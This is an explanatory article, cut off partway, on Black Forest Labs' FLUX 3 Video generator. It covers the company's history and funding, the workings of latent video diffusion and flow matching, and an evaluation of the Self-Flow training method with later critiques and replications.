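# FLUX 3 Video: Black Forest Labs' video generation model

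## Black Forest Labs and how video generators work (2022 to early 2026)

FLUX 3 Video is an AI model that makes short video clips with sound from a written description, still images or existing footage. Black Forest Labs (BFL), a company in Freiburg, south-west Germany, made the model and opened it to all developers on 4 August 2026. According to BFL's release post, *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1*, clips can be up to 20 seconds long and have a resolution of 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), which a further step can increase to 1080p. The model is part of FLUX 3, a larger model that BFL trained on images, video and audio together and first announced on 23 July in *FLUX 3* (2026).

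Until that summer, FLUX models generated only still images. Artlist (2026), a platform that offers FLUX 3 Video to its customers, describes it as the first FLUX release to generate video. But BFL's founders had worked on video before they started the company, and BFL had promised a video model on the day the company launched.

### From latent diffusion to Black Forest Labs

The company grew out of a university research group. Robin Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg, began a doctorate in the computer vision group there, and moved with the group to LMU Munich in 2021. Andreas Blattmann came to the same research from mechanical engineering in Karlsruhe. They and their later co-founders worked with Professor Björn Ommer on latent diffusion in Munich, according to *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI. A diffusion model is a network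 that learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can turn pure noise into a new picture. In latent diffusion, the network works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, rather than on the full grid of pixels.

Latent diffusion became the basis of Stable Diffusion, a 2022 text-to-image model that anyone could download and modify. Rombach and part of the team joined Stability AI, the British company behind the model, where they also worked on video. When Black Forest Labs (2024) introduced its team, it listed Stable Video Diffusion among the team's earlier work, along with Stable Diffusion XL and research on "rectified flow transformers", a type of model that this section explains below.

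The team left Stability AI in the spring of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former Stable Diffusion developers launch Flux, a new image model challenging Midjourney*. Ten people founded BFL that year. Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024), in *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, named Rombach, Blattmann and Patrick Esser as its leaders and as the original co-creators of Stable Diffusion. They also credited latent diffusion with influencing OpenAI's image models DALL-E 2 and 3 and its video model Sora. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had just invested in BFL, so they had an interest in praising the team. They also reported that nine of the ten most downloaded text-to-image models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, derived from Stable Diffusion, which does convey the reach of the earlier work.

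### Two years of image models

BFL launched on 1 August 2024 with FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It came in three versions with different terms of access, an approach BFL still follows. Customers could use the best version, FLUX.1 [pro], only through a paid API, which let their software send requests to BFL's servers. FLUX.1 [dev] had open weights, meaning anyone could download the parameters, but its licence ruled out commercial use. The fastest version, FLUX.1 [schnell], had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

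The launch post ended with a section headed "Up Next: SOTA Text-to-Video for All", where SOTA stands for "state of the art". It described FLUX.1 as the foundation for upcoming video systems that would offer "precise creation and editing at high definition and unprecedented speed". The post gave no release date, and Black Forest Labs made a video model generally available two years and three days later.

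BFL spent the time between on images, and much of that work dealt with control. On 29 May 2025 it released FLUX.1 Kontext. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Kontext and the BFL Playground* (2025) describes it as a family of models that take both text and images as a prompt, so a user could supply a photograph and ask for a change to it. Rombach, a BFL founder, later called Kontext the first model that could edit an image and keep a person's likeness intact. A video model must likewise keep a character the same from one frame to the next.

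FLUX.2 followed in late November 2025. Particle.news' *Black Forest Labs Debuts FLUX.2, Advanced Image Models With Open Weights* lists an open-weight version with 32 billion parameters, output of up to 4 megapixels and support for up to ten reference images at once. In March 2026 a team that included Esser and Rombach published *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Self-Flow, BFL's training method. The team used the FLUX.2 network design for all its text-to-image, video and audio experiments and changed only the component that compresses the data, so a design made for images could also be used for video and audio.

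### Funding

Training on video takes far more computing power than training on images, and BFL's funding grew in the same period. Andreessen Horowitz led a $31 million seed round, which BFL disclosed at launch, and then a Series A, which BFL did not announce at the time. On 1 December 2025, Black Forest Labs (2025) announced a $300 million Series B at a valuation of $3.25 billion, led by the investment firm AMP and Salesforce Ventures, and put the total raised so far at over $450 million. Subtracting the seed round and Series B leaves roughly $120 million for the Series A and any other unannounced funding. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs secures $300 million to accelerate its vision* identifies AMP with Anjney Midha, the first-named author of the Andreessen Horowitz statement of 2024, so one of the company's earliest backers also co-led its largest round.

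Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), dated 23 October, still gives the total as more than $450 million and lists a team of 100, which makes the company small for its new field.

Its income depends on the split that began with FLUX.1. *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable* (Lazarus, Fortune, 2026) describes the open-weight releases as a way to attract customers: developers try the model for free, and a large firm that wants to put it into a product has to buy a licence. Rombach told Lazarus that revenue is split about equally between paid usage and these licences. The company would not give the amounts. Firms including Adobe, Canva, Meta and Deutsche Telekom have built FLUX models into their products or workflows.

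### Compressing a clip into tokens

A video generator of this type has two main parts. One compresses video and restores it, and the other creates new material in compressed form.

The first part is needed because raw video contains so much data, most of it nearly redundant. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Ten seconds at 24 frames a second, the rate Artlist gives for FLUX 3 Video, makes 240 frames and about 664 million values. But a pixel in a blue sky resembles the pixels around it, and a wall behind a speaker hardly changes from frame to frame.

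An autoencoder exploits this. Its encoder turns the video into a much smaller block of numbers, and its decoder turns that block back into video. Developers train the two together so that the restored video looks as much as possible like the original. The small block is the "latent" code that gives latent diffusion its name. The generator works only with these codes, and the decoder turns the finished code into a clip. This saves a great deal of computing, but if the autoencoder cannot reproduce some fine texture or small lettering, the generator cannot produce it either.

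The code is a grid, and each cell holds a short list of numbers. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the list has 16 numbers (Batifol, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025). One cell, or a small group of neighbouring cells, makes a token, the unit that the generator processes. Chefer and colleagues write any piece of data as a sequence of N tokens with C numbers each, whether the tokens represent patches of an image, pieces of video or segments of sound. They used the Stable Diffusion autoencoder for text-to-image generation, the autoencoder of the video model Wan2.2 for video, and the Songbloom autoencoder for audio. Because each kind of data becomes a sequence of tokens, a single type of network can process all of them.

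### The diffusion transformer and the prompt

That network is a transformer, the same broad design that underlies chatbots. It is a stack of layers, each of which performs two operations. The first, called attention, computes a weight between each token and every other token, then updates each token with information from the others in proportion to those weights. A token that covers part of a hand can draw on the tokens for the wrist, the cup the hand is about to reach, and the same hand half a second earlier. The second operation transforms each token separately. A diffusion transformer takes noisy tokens as input and estimates how to make them less noisy.

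Attention by itself ignores order, so the network also needs information about each token's position. FLUX.1 supplied this through rotary positional embeddings, which rotate parts of each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position. In Kontext, Batifol and colleagues index every token by time, height and width. An image model has little use for a time coordinate, though it can use one to distinguish a reference picture from the picture being generated. Video models need the time coordinate, and BFL's models had it by mid-2025.

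A language model converts the written prompt into tokens, which the transformer processes together with the image tokens, so that the patch where a dog should appear can attend to the word "dog". After the last layer, the network discards the text tokens and passes only the image tokens to the decoder. The model learns to connect words with visual content by training on captioned pictures. Kontext also accepts pictures as prompts. It appends the input image's tokens to the sequence, so that the patches being generated can attend to them.

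### Flow matching

FLUX models learn to turn noise into data through flow matching, which BFL described at its launch as a simple and general method that includes diffusion as a special case. The networks are still called "diffusion transformers."

Chefer and colleagues set out the standard form. Call the tokens of a real clip x₀, and let x₁ be a block of random noise of the same size. A number t between 0 and 1 fixes how much noise goes into the mixture:

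xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean clip, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and in between it moves along a straight line from one to the other. The speed and direction of that movement, the velocity, is the same at every point of the line:

dxₜ/dt = x₁ − x₀

During training the network f sees the mixture xₜ and the value of t, along with the prompt if there is one, and has to predict this velocity. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the average squared error of the prediction over many clips, noise samples and values of t:

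L = E ‖f(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

As a simplified example, suppose a single number replaces the whole clip, with data value x₀ = 2, noise x₁ = −1 and t = 0.3. The mixture is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. The network receives 1.1 and 0.3, and the correct output is −3. Going back from t = 0.3 to t = 0 means subtracting 0.3 × (−3) from 1.1, which gives 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, the original value.

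Generation uses the same step without a known original. The computer starts with fresh noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict the velocity, and moves the sample a short distance in the opposite direction. It repeats this from the new position until t reaches 0. This solves the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) backwards in time. The decoder then converts the result into video.

A single jump from t = 1 to t = 0 is not enough, even though the lines are straight. Suppose that the data contain only two values, 2 and −2, equally often, and that the starting noise is again −1. Pure noise carries no information about which value it belongs to, so the velocity could be −3 (if the data value is 2) or 1 (if it is −2). The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, −1. A full jump with that velocity ends at 0, halfway between the two data values. With pictures, the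 same averaging produces a blur of all the images that the prompt allows.

Short steps avoid this. A step of 0.1 takes the value from −1 to −0.9, with t now at 0.9. The mixture now contains a trace of data, and if the noise is normally distributed, the odds are about 61 to 39 in favour of −2. The next prediction therefore shifts toward −2, each further step increases the odds of −2, and the path ends there. This process tends to settle large features, such as the layout of a scene, early and fine detail late.

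Every step requires a full run of the network, so the compute needed to generate a clip with a given model is roughly the number of steps times the compute for one run. Developers can train a model to use fewer steps, as BFL did with FLUX.1 [schnell] in 2024, but each run still takes a lot of compute for video.

### Why video is costly

BFL has not published how strongly FLUX 3 compresses video, so a count of its tokens has to rest on assumed figures and can only illustrate the scale. Suppose that an autoencoder reduces height and width by a factor of 16 each and merges every four frames into one, and that each cell of the resulting grid is a token. A 720p frame then becomes a grid of 80 by 45, or 3,600 tokens. The 240 frames of a ten-second clip become 60 such grids:

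60 × 80 × 45 = 216,000 tokens

A single image of the same size needs 3,600 tokens. The clip has 60 times as many, so the work of transforming each token separately also grows 60-fold. Attention grows faster because it compares tokens in pairs. If every token attends to every other, the image requires about 13 million comparisons per layer and the clip about 47 billion, 3,600 times as many. A stronger autoencoder lowers all these figures. For instance, grouping four neighbouring cells into one token would reduce the clip to about 54,000 tokens, still 15 times as many as the ungrouped image.

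| Material (assumed compression) | Tokens | Pairs per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| One 720p image | 3,600 | 13 million |
| 10 seconds at 720p | 216,000 | 47 billion |
| 20 seconds at 720p | 432,000 | 187 billion |
| 10 seconds at 1080p | 486,000 | 236 billion |

Doubling the length of a clip quadruples the pairs, and going from 720p to 1080p multiplies them by about five. These ratios hold at any level of compression, as long as it is the same across the rows. They are probably why BFL generates at 720p and enlarges the result afterwards, although its release post does not explain the choice. They also fit the only figure BFL has given about the computation used in training. *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), a BFL post about using FLUX 3 in robots, attributes over 95% of the total computation to video prediction.

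### Sound in the same pass

According to the same post, audio makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video with sound. In the ten-second example, that would be fewer than 1,100 audio tokens, compared with 216,000 for the picture.

FLUX 3 Video generates picture and sound together in one pass. The other way to give a generated clip a soundtrack is to produce a silent video first and pass it to a second model, which creates matching sound. When FLUX 3 launched, VentureBeat reported that BFL had trained one model on images, video and audio, whereas other products may put a separate model for each behind a common interface.

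In the two-stage method, the video is final before the sound model starts. If an actor's mouth closes too early for the last word of a sentence, the sound model can rush the word or let it run on over closed lips, but it cannot change the mouth. A joint model starts with both audio and video as noise and removes the noise from them together. At each step, it can adjust the lips and the speech to match each other, and it can align the crack of a breaking plate with the impact.

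In theory, generating video and sound separately could work just as well as generating them together, which limits this argument. The probability of a video and its soundtrack together equals the probability of the video multiplied by the probability of the soundtrack given that video, so a perfect silent-video model followed by a perfect sound model would produce the same distribution of clips as a perfect joint model. The advantage of a single pass is practical. In a two-stage system, the first model has to generate lip movements for speech that doesn't exist yet, and the second has to infer the intended words from the video and can't correct any errors in it.

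Black Forest Labs makes a related argument about training. It argues that once a model has learned how things move, which is the hard part, it will also learn how events cause sounds, and can then match speech to lips and noises to impacts with little extra computation. The token share supports the claim about computation, but the post doesn't test the claim about quality against a system that adds sound afterwards.

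## March 2026: Self-Flow, the training method behind FLUX 3

A model that generates images, video and sound together needs a training method that suits all three. Flow matching works on any sequence of tokens, but the usual way to improve it relies on a second network that other researchers trained on one kind of data, mostly photographs. In March 2026, Chefer and colleagues proposed Self-Flow, which replaces that network with a slowly changing copy of the model itself. Four months later, Black Forest Labs said that FLUX 3 "builds on Self-Flow", with much more computing power and data.

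### Why flow models learn weak features

A token's features are the numbers that a layer computes for it. Good features reflect content, so two patches of dog fur have similar features even if their colour and lighting differ. Researchers often test this with linear probing, in which they freeze the network and train a simple linear classifier to identify the object in a picture from the features alone. Higher accuracy means the features contain more information about the content.

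Flow matching rewards such features only indirectly. It adds the same amount of noise to every token, and Chefer and colleagues argue that a network can often remove this noise using local information. For instance, it can restore a noisy patch of brick wall from the surrounding bricks, without representing the house. The errors are worst in structures that span a whole picture. In one sample video from the paper's baseline models, a dancing woman's limbs disappear as she moves.

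The standard remedy is representation alignment, or REPA, which Sihyun Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes good features from an encoder, a network that turns pictures into features and cannot generate anything. During training, the encoder processes the clean picture while the generator processes the noisy one. A small extra network, the projection head, converts the generator's features from a middle layer into the encoder's format. The loss then has two parts:

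L = L_gen + λ·L_align

L_gen is the flow-matching loss from the previous section, L_align falls as the two sets of features become more alike, and λ sets the balance between the two. The encoder stays frozen (its parameters don't change), and developers discard it after training. They usually use the 86-million-parameter version of DINOv2, which Meta trained to group images by similarity.

REPA greatly reduces the number of training steps a model needs. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaffold Then Internalize* that SiT-XL, a widely used research model with about 675 million parameters, reached an FID of 7.90 after 400,000 training steps with REPA. Without REPA, its FID was 8.30 after 7 million steps.

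FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better. Researchers pass both sets through an image-recognition network called Inception and compare the statistics of the resulting features. Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *MiniDog*, a small training course for beginners, give the formula:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

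μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together; r and g denote real and generated images. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID would be the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. FID depends on the reference images and the sampling procedure, so values are comparable only when both are the same.

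### When a stronger encoder gives worse results

Chefer and colleagues found that REPA produced worse images when they replaced its small DINOv2 encoder with stronger ones, although a stronger encoder should help if REPA works by passing on good features. They tested a larger DINOv2 and two versions of its successor, DINOv3. The smallest and weakest encoder gave the best FID, and the most capable one gave the worst. The team concluded that a fixed encoder becomes a bottleneck because the generator depends on features that serve a different goal.

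Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, had already found a more specific cause. They used 27 encoders with REPA and compared the resulting image quality, measured by FID, with two properties of each encoder. Accuracy at recognising objects hardly predicted FID (absolute correlation 0.26), but spatial structure, meaning how much more alike nearby patches are than distant ones, predicted it well (above 0.84). When they added a summary of the whole image to every DINOv2 patch, recognition accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4.

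Their fix, iREPA, changes the projection head to preserve relations between neighbouring patches, and subtracts much of the information that all patches share. Esmailizadeh and colleagues tried both methods on a tiny model with 22 million parameters, using 26,000 pictures of dogs. DINOv3 did worse than DINOv2 under REPA (10.12 against 8.80, where lower is better) but slightly better under iREPA (8.46 against 8.68). This is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that part of the DINO result comes from how REPA transfers features, so outside encoders themselves may be less of a bottleneck than BFL's team argues.

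For video, alignment with two encoders that seem well suited to the task gave worse results than plain flow matching. Chefer and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which works like FID but uses features from a video network. Plain flow matching scored 50.95. Alignment with V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, scored 53.55, and alignment with Depth Anything 3, which infers three-dimensional shape, scored 51.52. Alignment with DINOv2, an image encoder, improved FVD to 49.59, although the FID of individual frames was slightly worse than with plain flow matching (9.39 against 9.28).

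The team suspects that relations over time are harder to learn than relations in space, and that a mismatch between the training objectives of the encoder and the generator therefore does more harm. Still, V-JEPA contains useful information about motion. *PhysForce* (2026) uses it to score generated clips, giving a low reward to those that depart from what V-JEPA predicts from the preceding frames. According to the paper, these rewards make videos from several generators more physically plausible. Other researchers keep the encoder but align the relations between tokens, or features specific to motion, as *MiMaAlign* (2026) describes. The poor V-JEPA 2 result is therefore evidence against copying its features token by token, but not against other uses of outside encoders.

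### Two noise levels in one training example

Self-Flow takes its target features from the generator. A network that receives a cleaner version of a clip can compute better features than one that receives a noisier version, so the cleaner run can serve as a teacher for the noisier one. For each training example, the method works as follows:

1. Draw two noise levels, t and s, independently from the same distribution.
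2. Choose a random set of tokens, the mask. Each token has the same chance of being in it, at most one half. The paper uses 25% for images, 50% for audio and 10% for video, where neighbouring frames are very similar.
3. Add noise at level s to the tokens in the mask and at level t to all others.
4. Give this mixed version to the student, the network in training, along with the noise level of every token. The student predicts the velocity of each token, as in ordinary flow matching.
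5. Give the teacher the same clip with every token at the lower of the two levels.
6. Compare the student's features from about 30% of the way through its layers with the teacher's from about 70%, where features tend to carry more meaning.

The loss adjusts only the student. The teacher has the same design, and its parameters are a moving average of the student's. After every step, each teacher parameter becomes 0.9999 times its old value plus 0.0001 times the student's value. The teacher therefore changes slowly and gives the student a stable target.

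For the comparison in step 6, Chefer and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The feature loss is the negative of this value, averaged over tokens and training examples, after a projection head has converted the student's features:

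L_rep = −E cos(student features, teacher features)

The combined loss adds it to the flow-matching loss:

L = L_gen + γ·L_rep, with γ = 0.8

Consider a clip of eight tokens with t = 0.8 and s = 0.3, where the mask contains tokens 3 and 6.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the mask | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Noise level, student | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
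| Noise level, teacher | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose each token is a single number, and token 1 has the data value 2 and the noise value −1 from the earlier example. For this token, the student receives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, and the teacher receives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. The student still has to predict the velocity −3, and its features for token 1 also have to match those that the teacher computes from eight fairly clean tokens.

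Only tokens 3 and 6 give the student a clear view. If one covers a dog's ear and the other its paw, representing the whole dog helps the student predict the remaining features. The mask marks the cleaner tokens in this draw because s is lower than t. If the two levels were swapped, six tokens would be fairly clean and two very noisy.

Generation works as before, without a teacher or a projection head, so Self-Flow adds nothing to the cost of generating a clip.

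### Why full masking and independent noise fail

Two simpler methods also make some tokens less informative than others. Full masking replaces some tokens with pure noise, as in models that learn to fill in blanks. Diffusion forcing, a method from 2024, draws a separate noise level for each token. Chefer and colleagues tried both, and each produced clearly worse images than plain flow matching.

They attribute this to a mismatch between training and generation. Generation starts with every token at pure noise and ends with every token nearly clean, so the network must be trained on inputs that are noisy throughout or clean throughout. If noise levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, plain flow matching, which uses one level for all tokens, puts every token above 0.9 in one training example in ten. With a separate level for each of eight tokens, the chance that all eight are above 0.9 is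 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The images in these experiments have 256 tokens, which makes the chance far smaller. Full masking has a similar drawback because it mixes tokens that contain no information with tokens that contain a lot.

With two noise levels, both exceed 0.9 in one example out of a hundred, so the network still gets some training on the start of generation. Each individual token's noise level also has exactly the same distribution as in plain flow matching. Chefer and colleagues call this scheme dual-timestep scheduling. It improved images slightly even without the feature loss.

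### Results for images, video and sound

The main experiments compare Self-Flow with plain flow matching, REPA and SRA (self-representation alignment). Like Self-Flow, SRA trains the model to match the features of an averaged copy of itself that receives less noisy input, but SRA gives all the student's tokens the same noise level. The ImageNet test uses SiT-XL, which generates a picture for one of 1,000 categories. The other tests use written prompts and a FLUX.2-style network with about 625 million parameters. Audio is measured by Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which is also related to FID. Lower scores are better on every measure.

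| Test | Training data | Plain flow matching | SRA | Best outside encoder | Self-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (FID) | 1.28 million images | 8.30 | 7.27 | 5.89 (DINOv2) | 5.70 |
| Text-to-image (FID) | 20 million images | 4.08 | 3.70 | 3.92 (DINOv2) | 3.61 |
| Text-to-video (FVD) | 6 million videos | 50.95 | 49.75 | 49.59 (DINOv2) | 47.81 |
| Text-to-audio (FAD) | 1 million clips | 148.87 | 147.22 | 148.88 (MERT) | 145.65 |

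On ImageNet, Self-Flow overtakes REPA only after about 3 million of the 4 million training steps, and its final lead is narrow. REPA still finishes with the better Inception Score (157.66 against 151.40), which measures how varied and easy to recognise the images are. Chefer and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training data included ImageNet itself and many similar pictures, so REPA has an advantage on this test. The plain model in the table came last despite training for 7 million steps.

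REPA has less of an advantage in text-to-image generation, where Self-Flow learned about 2.8 times as fast as REPA. Self-Flow's images were also closer to real ones when the team measured the distance with DINOv2's features (167.98 against 173.35), even though REPA trains the generator to match those features. Self-Flow's lead over SRA is much smaller. Self-Flow improves on plain flow matching by 0.47 points and SRA by 0.38, so most of the gain for images comes from training the model to match a copy of itself that receives less noisy input, with or without a second noise level.

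For video, SRA achieves only 1.20 of the 3.14 points, so the second noise level seems to matter more when frames follow one another. Chefer and colleagues suggest that an ordinary video model can rely on copying from neighbouring frames, and that the mask makes this less useful. The test used small, short clips of 45 frames at 192p, which last under two seconds at 24 frames a second.

The audio clips were ten-second pieces of music, and the outside encoder was MERT, a network for understanding music. MERT made no difference on the measure in the table but helped slightly on two other versions of FAD, so the case against outside encoders is weaker for sound than for video. The team ran several settings for each method and reported the best combination. Self-Flow had more chances of a good result because the team also tried four mask ratios for it, although it also compared well across the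 range of settings.

### Larger models and three modalities

To test how Self-Flow and REPA scale, Chefer and colleagues trained text-to-image models with 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with each increase in size, and its 625-million-parameter model beat the 1-billion-parameter REPA model. This is the paper's best evidence that the method suits large models, but the test covered only still images, and the largest model was only about 3.4 times the size of the smallest.

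The team then trained one network of about 625 million parameters on 200 million images, 6 million videos and 1 million audio clips. Each modality (kind of data) had its own input and output layers, and all the layers in between were shared. Each training step used a single modality, with images in 57% of steps, video in 30% and audio in 13%. The team tried five weightings of the modalities in the loss. Across these, Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on every measure, by 3–9% on FID for images, 4–9% on FVD for video and 1–3% on the main audio distance. This experiment did not include REPA or SRA.

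The same runs show that modalities compete for capacity in a network of this size. When the weighting favoured video instead of images, Self-Flow's FVD improved from 96.7 to 58.0, but its FID worsened from 2.74 to 3.19.

In a further test, models had to continue a single starting image as a video with sound. Models previously trained on all three modalities produced better video than those trained only on video, even with the same number of video examples. This supports BFL's decision to train FLUX 3 on multiple modalities together. The training method also mattered, since a Self-Flow model previously trained only on video beat a plain flow-matching model previously trained on all three modalities.

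The largest model in the paper has 4 billion parameters. VentureBeat reports that its training data consisted of 200 million images, 6 million videos and 2 million pairs of audio and video. Chefer and colleagues trained it for only 100,000 steps on high-resolution material and used it to generate samples, such as signs with legible lettering. The samples give an impression of quality at a larger scale, but there are no figures to compare with those for the smaller models.

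### A test with robot actions

Black Forest Labs presents Self-Flow as a path toward "world models", which would combine the realism of video generators with the understanding needed for planning. FVD measures how closely generated clips statistically resemble real ones, so it provides little evidence of that understanding. One experiment tests it more directly, because the outcome depends on handling objects successfully.

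Chefer and colleagues further trained two versions of the three-modality model, one from Self-Flow and one from plain flow matching, on 73,500 recordings of a robot arm from the RT-1 dataset. They then tested both in SIMPLER, a robot simulator. Given a picture of the scene and an instruction, the model predicts 49 video frames and six actions, each a list of seven numbers that control the arm and gripper. The simulator carries out the actions and returns a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

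After 30,000 training steps, the Self-Flow version did better on all four groups of tasks. The plain version failed every attempt to open a drawer and place an object inside. After 100,000 steps, the two versions were about equal at picking up a can and at opening or closing a drawer, but Self-Flow was still clearly better at tasks with two objects or several stages.

Self-Flow therefore helps most on the hardest tasks, which fits the idea that its features capture relations between objects. But the team ran the drawer-and-object tasks only seven times per evaluation and evaluated each version twice, so one extra success changes the rate by about seven percentage points. The team also left out REPA and SRA, so the experiment can't show whether another method of improving features would have done as well.

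### Which parts matter

Chefer and colleagues tested Self-Flow on ImageNet with parts removed one at a time. Removing the feature loss worsened FID by more than four points, and removing only the mask worsened it by more than one. Restricting the second noise level to at most 0.2 below the first worsened FID almost as much as removing the mask, so the two levels need to be able to differ widely. The exact choice of layers mattered little as long as the teacher's layer was deep enough and the student's was not too deep.

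Two noise levels help, but later work has cast doubt on the paper's explanation of why. According to Chefer and colleagues, the student learns to infer noisy tokens from cleaner ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a smaller ImageNet model in *From SRA to Self-Flow*. They kept both noise levels but blocked attention between tokens with different levels, so the student could not use cleaner tokens to infer noisier ones. If the explanation were right, image quality should have dropped. Instead, with a quarter of the tokens in the mask, FID improved slightly, from 25.19 to 25.06.

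Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second noise level acts mainly as data augmentation, giving the network more varied versions of each picture. Their result depends on the size of the mask. When the mask covered half the tokens, blocking attention worsened FID from 24.39 to 38.19. They attribute this to a lack of training on whole images. When they trained on ordinary whole images a quarter of the time, FID recovered to 24.15.

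The team also developed SRA and proposes its own successor to Self-Flow, so it has a stake in the answer. But its experiment is well designed and makes the original explanation unlikely for images. Nobody in this exchange has run the equivalent test for video, where the second noise level brought a larger share of the gain.

Wu, Wang and Wei (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Rice, raise a related doubt in *Representation by Design in Generation*. They note that Self-Flow improved peak linear probing accuracy by only about one percentage point over plain flow matching. They added a further loss that makes the features of two noisy versions of the same image agree. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.1%, but ImageNet FID worsened slightly, from 5.12 to 5.26. In a text-to-image test, however, the extra loss improved FID from 2.52 to 2.37. Better features can evidently help generation, but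 a large improvement in features doesn't guarantee better pictures.

### Replications and rival methods

Wu and colleagues' baseline, a version of Self-Flow trained on ImageNet, is also the closest thing to an independent replication. It reached an FID of 5.12 after 1 million steps. This shows that the method trains well outside BFL, but the figure can't be compared directly with BFL's 5.70 because Wu and colleagues gave the student two noisy versions of each image per step and generated images with a different procedure.

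Self-Flow compares less favourably with REPA in normal use. Image generators usually apply classifier-free guidance: at each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Chefer and colleagues left guidance out of their measurements to keep the comparison neutral. With guidance, Jiang and colleagues report an FID of 1.42 for REPA and 1.47 for Self-Flow on ImageNet, and 2.08 and 2.12 at twice the resolution. The differences are small, but they put REPA ahead, contrary to BFL's claim to have overtaken outside encoders on this test.

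Methods with an outside encoder have also improved. Fu and colleagues insert DINOv2's features into the generator early in training, then remove them and train the generator to reproduce them itself. Combined with REPA, this method reached an FID of 6.33 after 400,000 steps, compared with 7.90 for REPA alone. For a developer with a limited budget and an image task close to ImageNet, it is faster than Self-Flow, which needed about 3 million steps to catch up with REPA.

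*RepFlow* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a pretrained encoder, but does so by training a separate encoder alongside the generator. This encoder learns to predict the generator's internal features from partly hidden pictures, and its own features then guide the generator. On ImageNet without category labels, FID fell from 32.83 to 19.43.

These rivals weaken the case for Self-Flow as the best method for images, but they do not address video or sound, where Self-Flow had its clearest advantage over outside encoders and where BFL needed it.

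### From 625 million parameters to FLUX 3

Each training step takes more computation with Self-Flow because the teacher has to process every example too. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so one extra forward pass adds at most a third. If Self-Flow needs 2.8 times fewer steps than REPA, as it did on text-to-image, it would still use only about half the computation. The saving also depends on the distribution the noise levels are drawn from. In BFL's tests, a better distribution helped both methods but widened the gap between them, so a poor choice would hurt Self-Flow more.

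Chefer and seven colleagues wrote the paper, which was accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. All eight work at BFL, and one is also at MIT. The ImageNet result is the easiest for outsiders to check, because the dataset is public and the team has released code for generating images with that model. The text-to-image and text-to-video results rely on BFL's internal image and video collections. An independent team can therefore test the method on other videos, but can't repeat the text-to-video experiment, which is the most relevant one to FLUX 3 Video.

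FLUX 3 works at a much larger scale than the paper's experiments. A training clip in the paper had about 3,000 tokens, while the earlier estimate for a 20-second clip at 720p was 432,000, about 140 times as many. BFL has not given the size of FLUX 3, but Black Forest Labs' *Research* lists a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that the company built on the FLUX 3 backbone. That model is more than ten times the size of the models in most of the paper's experiments.

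The small experiments make it plausible that Self-Flow helped FLUX 3. It improved on plain flow matching for images, video and audio, whether a network handled one of them or all three, and its lead over REPA grew with model size in the one test of scaling. It is unclear how much Self-Flow helped FLUX 3. BFL's chart in the FLUX 3 announcement compares it with plain flow matching but not with REPA or SRA. FLUX 3 also had far more data and computing power than the models in the paper, and either could account for much of its quality. To separate these effects, BFL would have to train a second model of the same size on the same data with plain flow matching, and few companies would pay for that just to make a comparison.

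## July 2026: one model for images, video, sound and robot actions

On 23 July 2026, BFL announced FLUX 3 and opened its video generator to early users. The same day, it published a second post about robots built by mimic robotics, a Zurich company, that run on an early version of the model. BFL claims in both posts that a network that learns to predict video well also learns how the physical world behaves, so it can be the basis for controlling robots as well as making clips.

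### Why train on everything at once

Black Forest Labs describes each modality as a "projection" of one reality, recorded by a sensor that loses some information. An image captures how things are arranged at one moment. Video adds motion, which gives evidence of physical laws. Sound carries information about causes that a camera misses, and language connects these to goals and instructions.

BFL argues that training on one modality gives a good model of only that view of the world, while training on all of them also teaches the model how each one constrains the others. For example, a photograph of a tumbler in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, and may not show whether it is glass or clear plastic. A few more frames show which way it is moving, and the sound of impact shows what it is made of.

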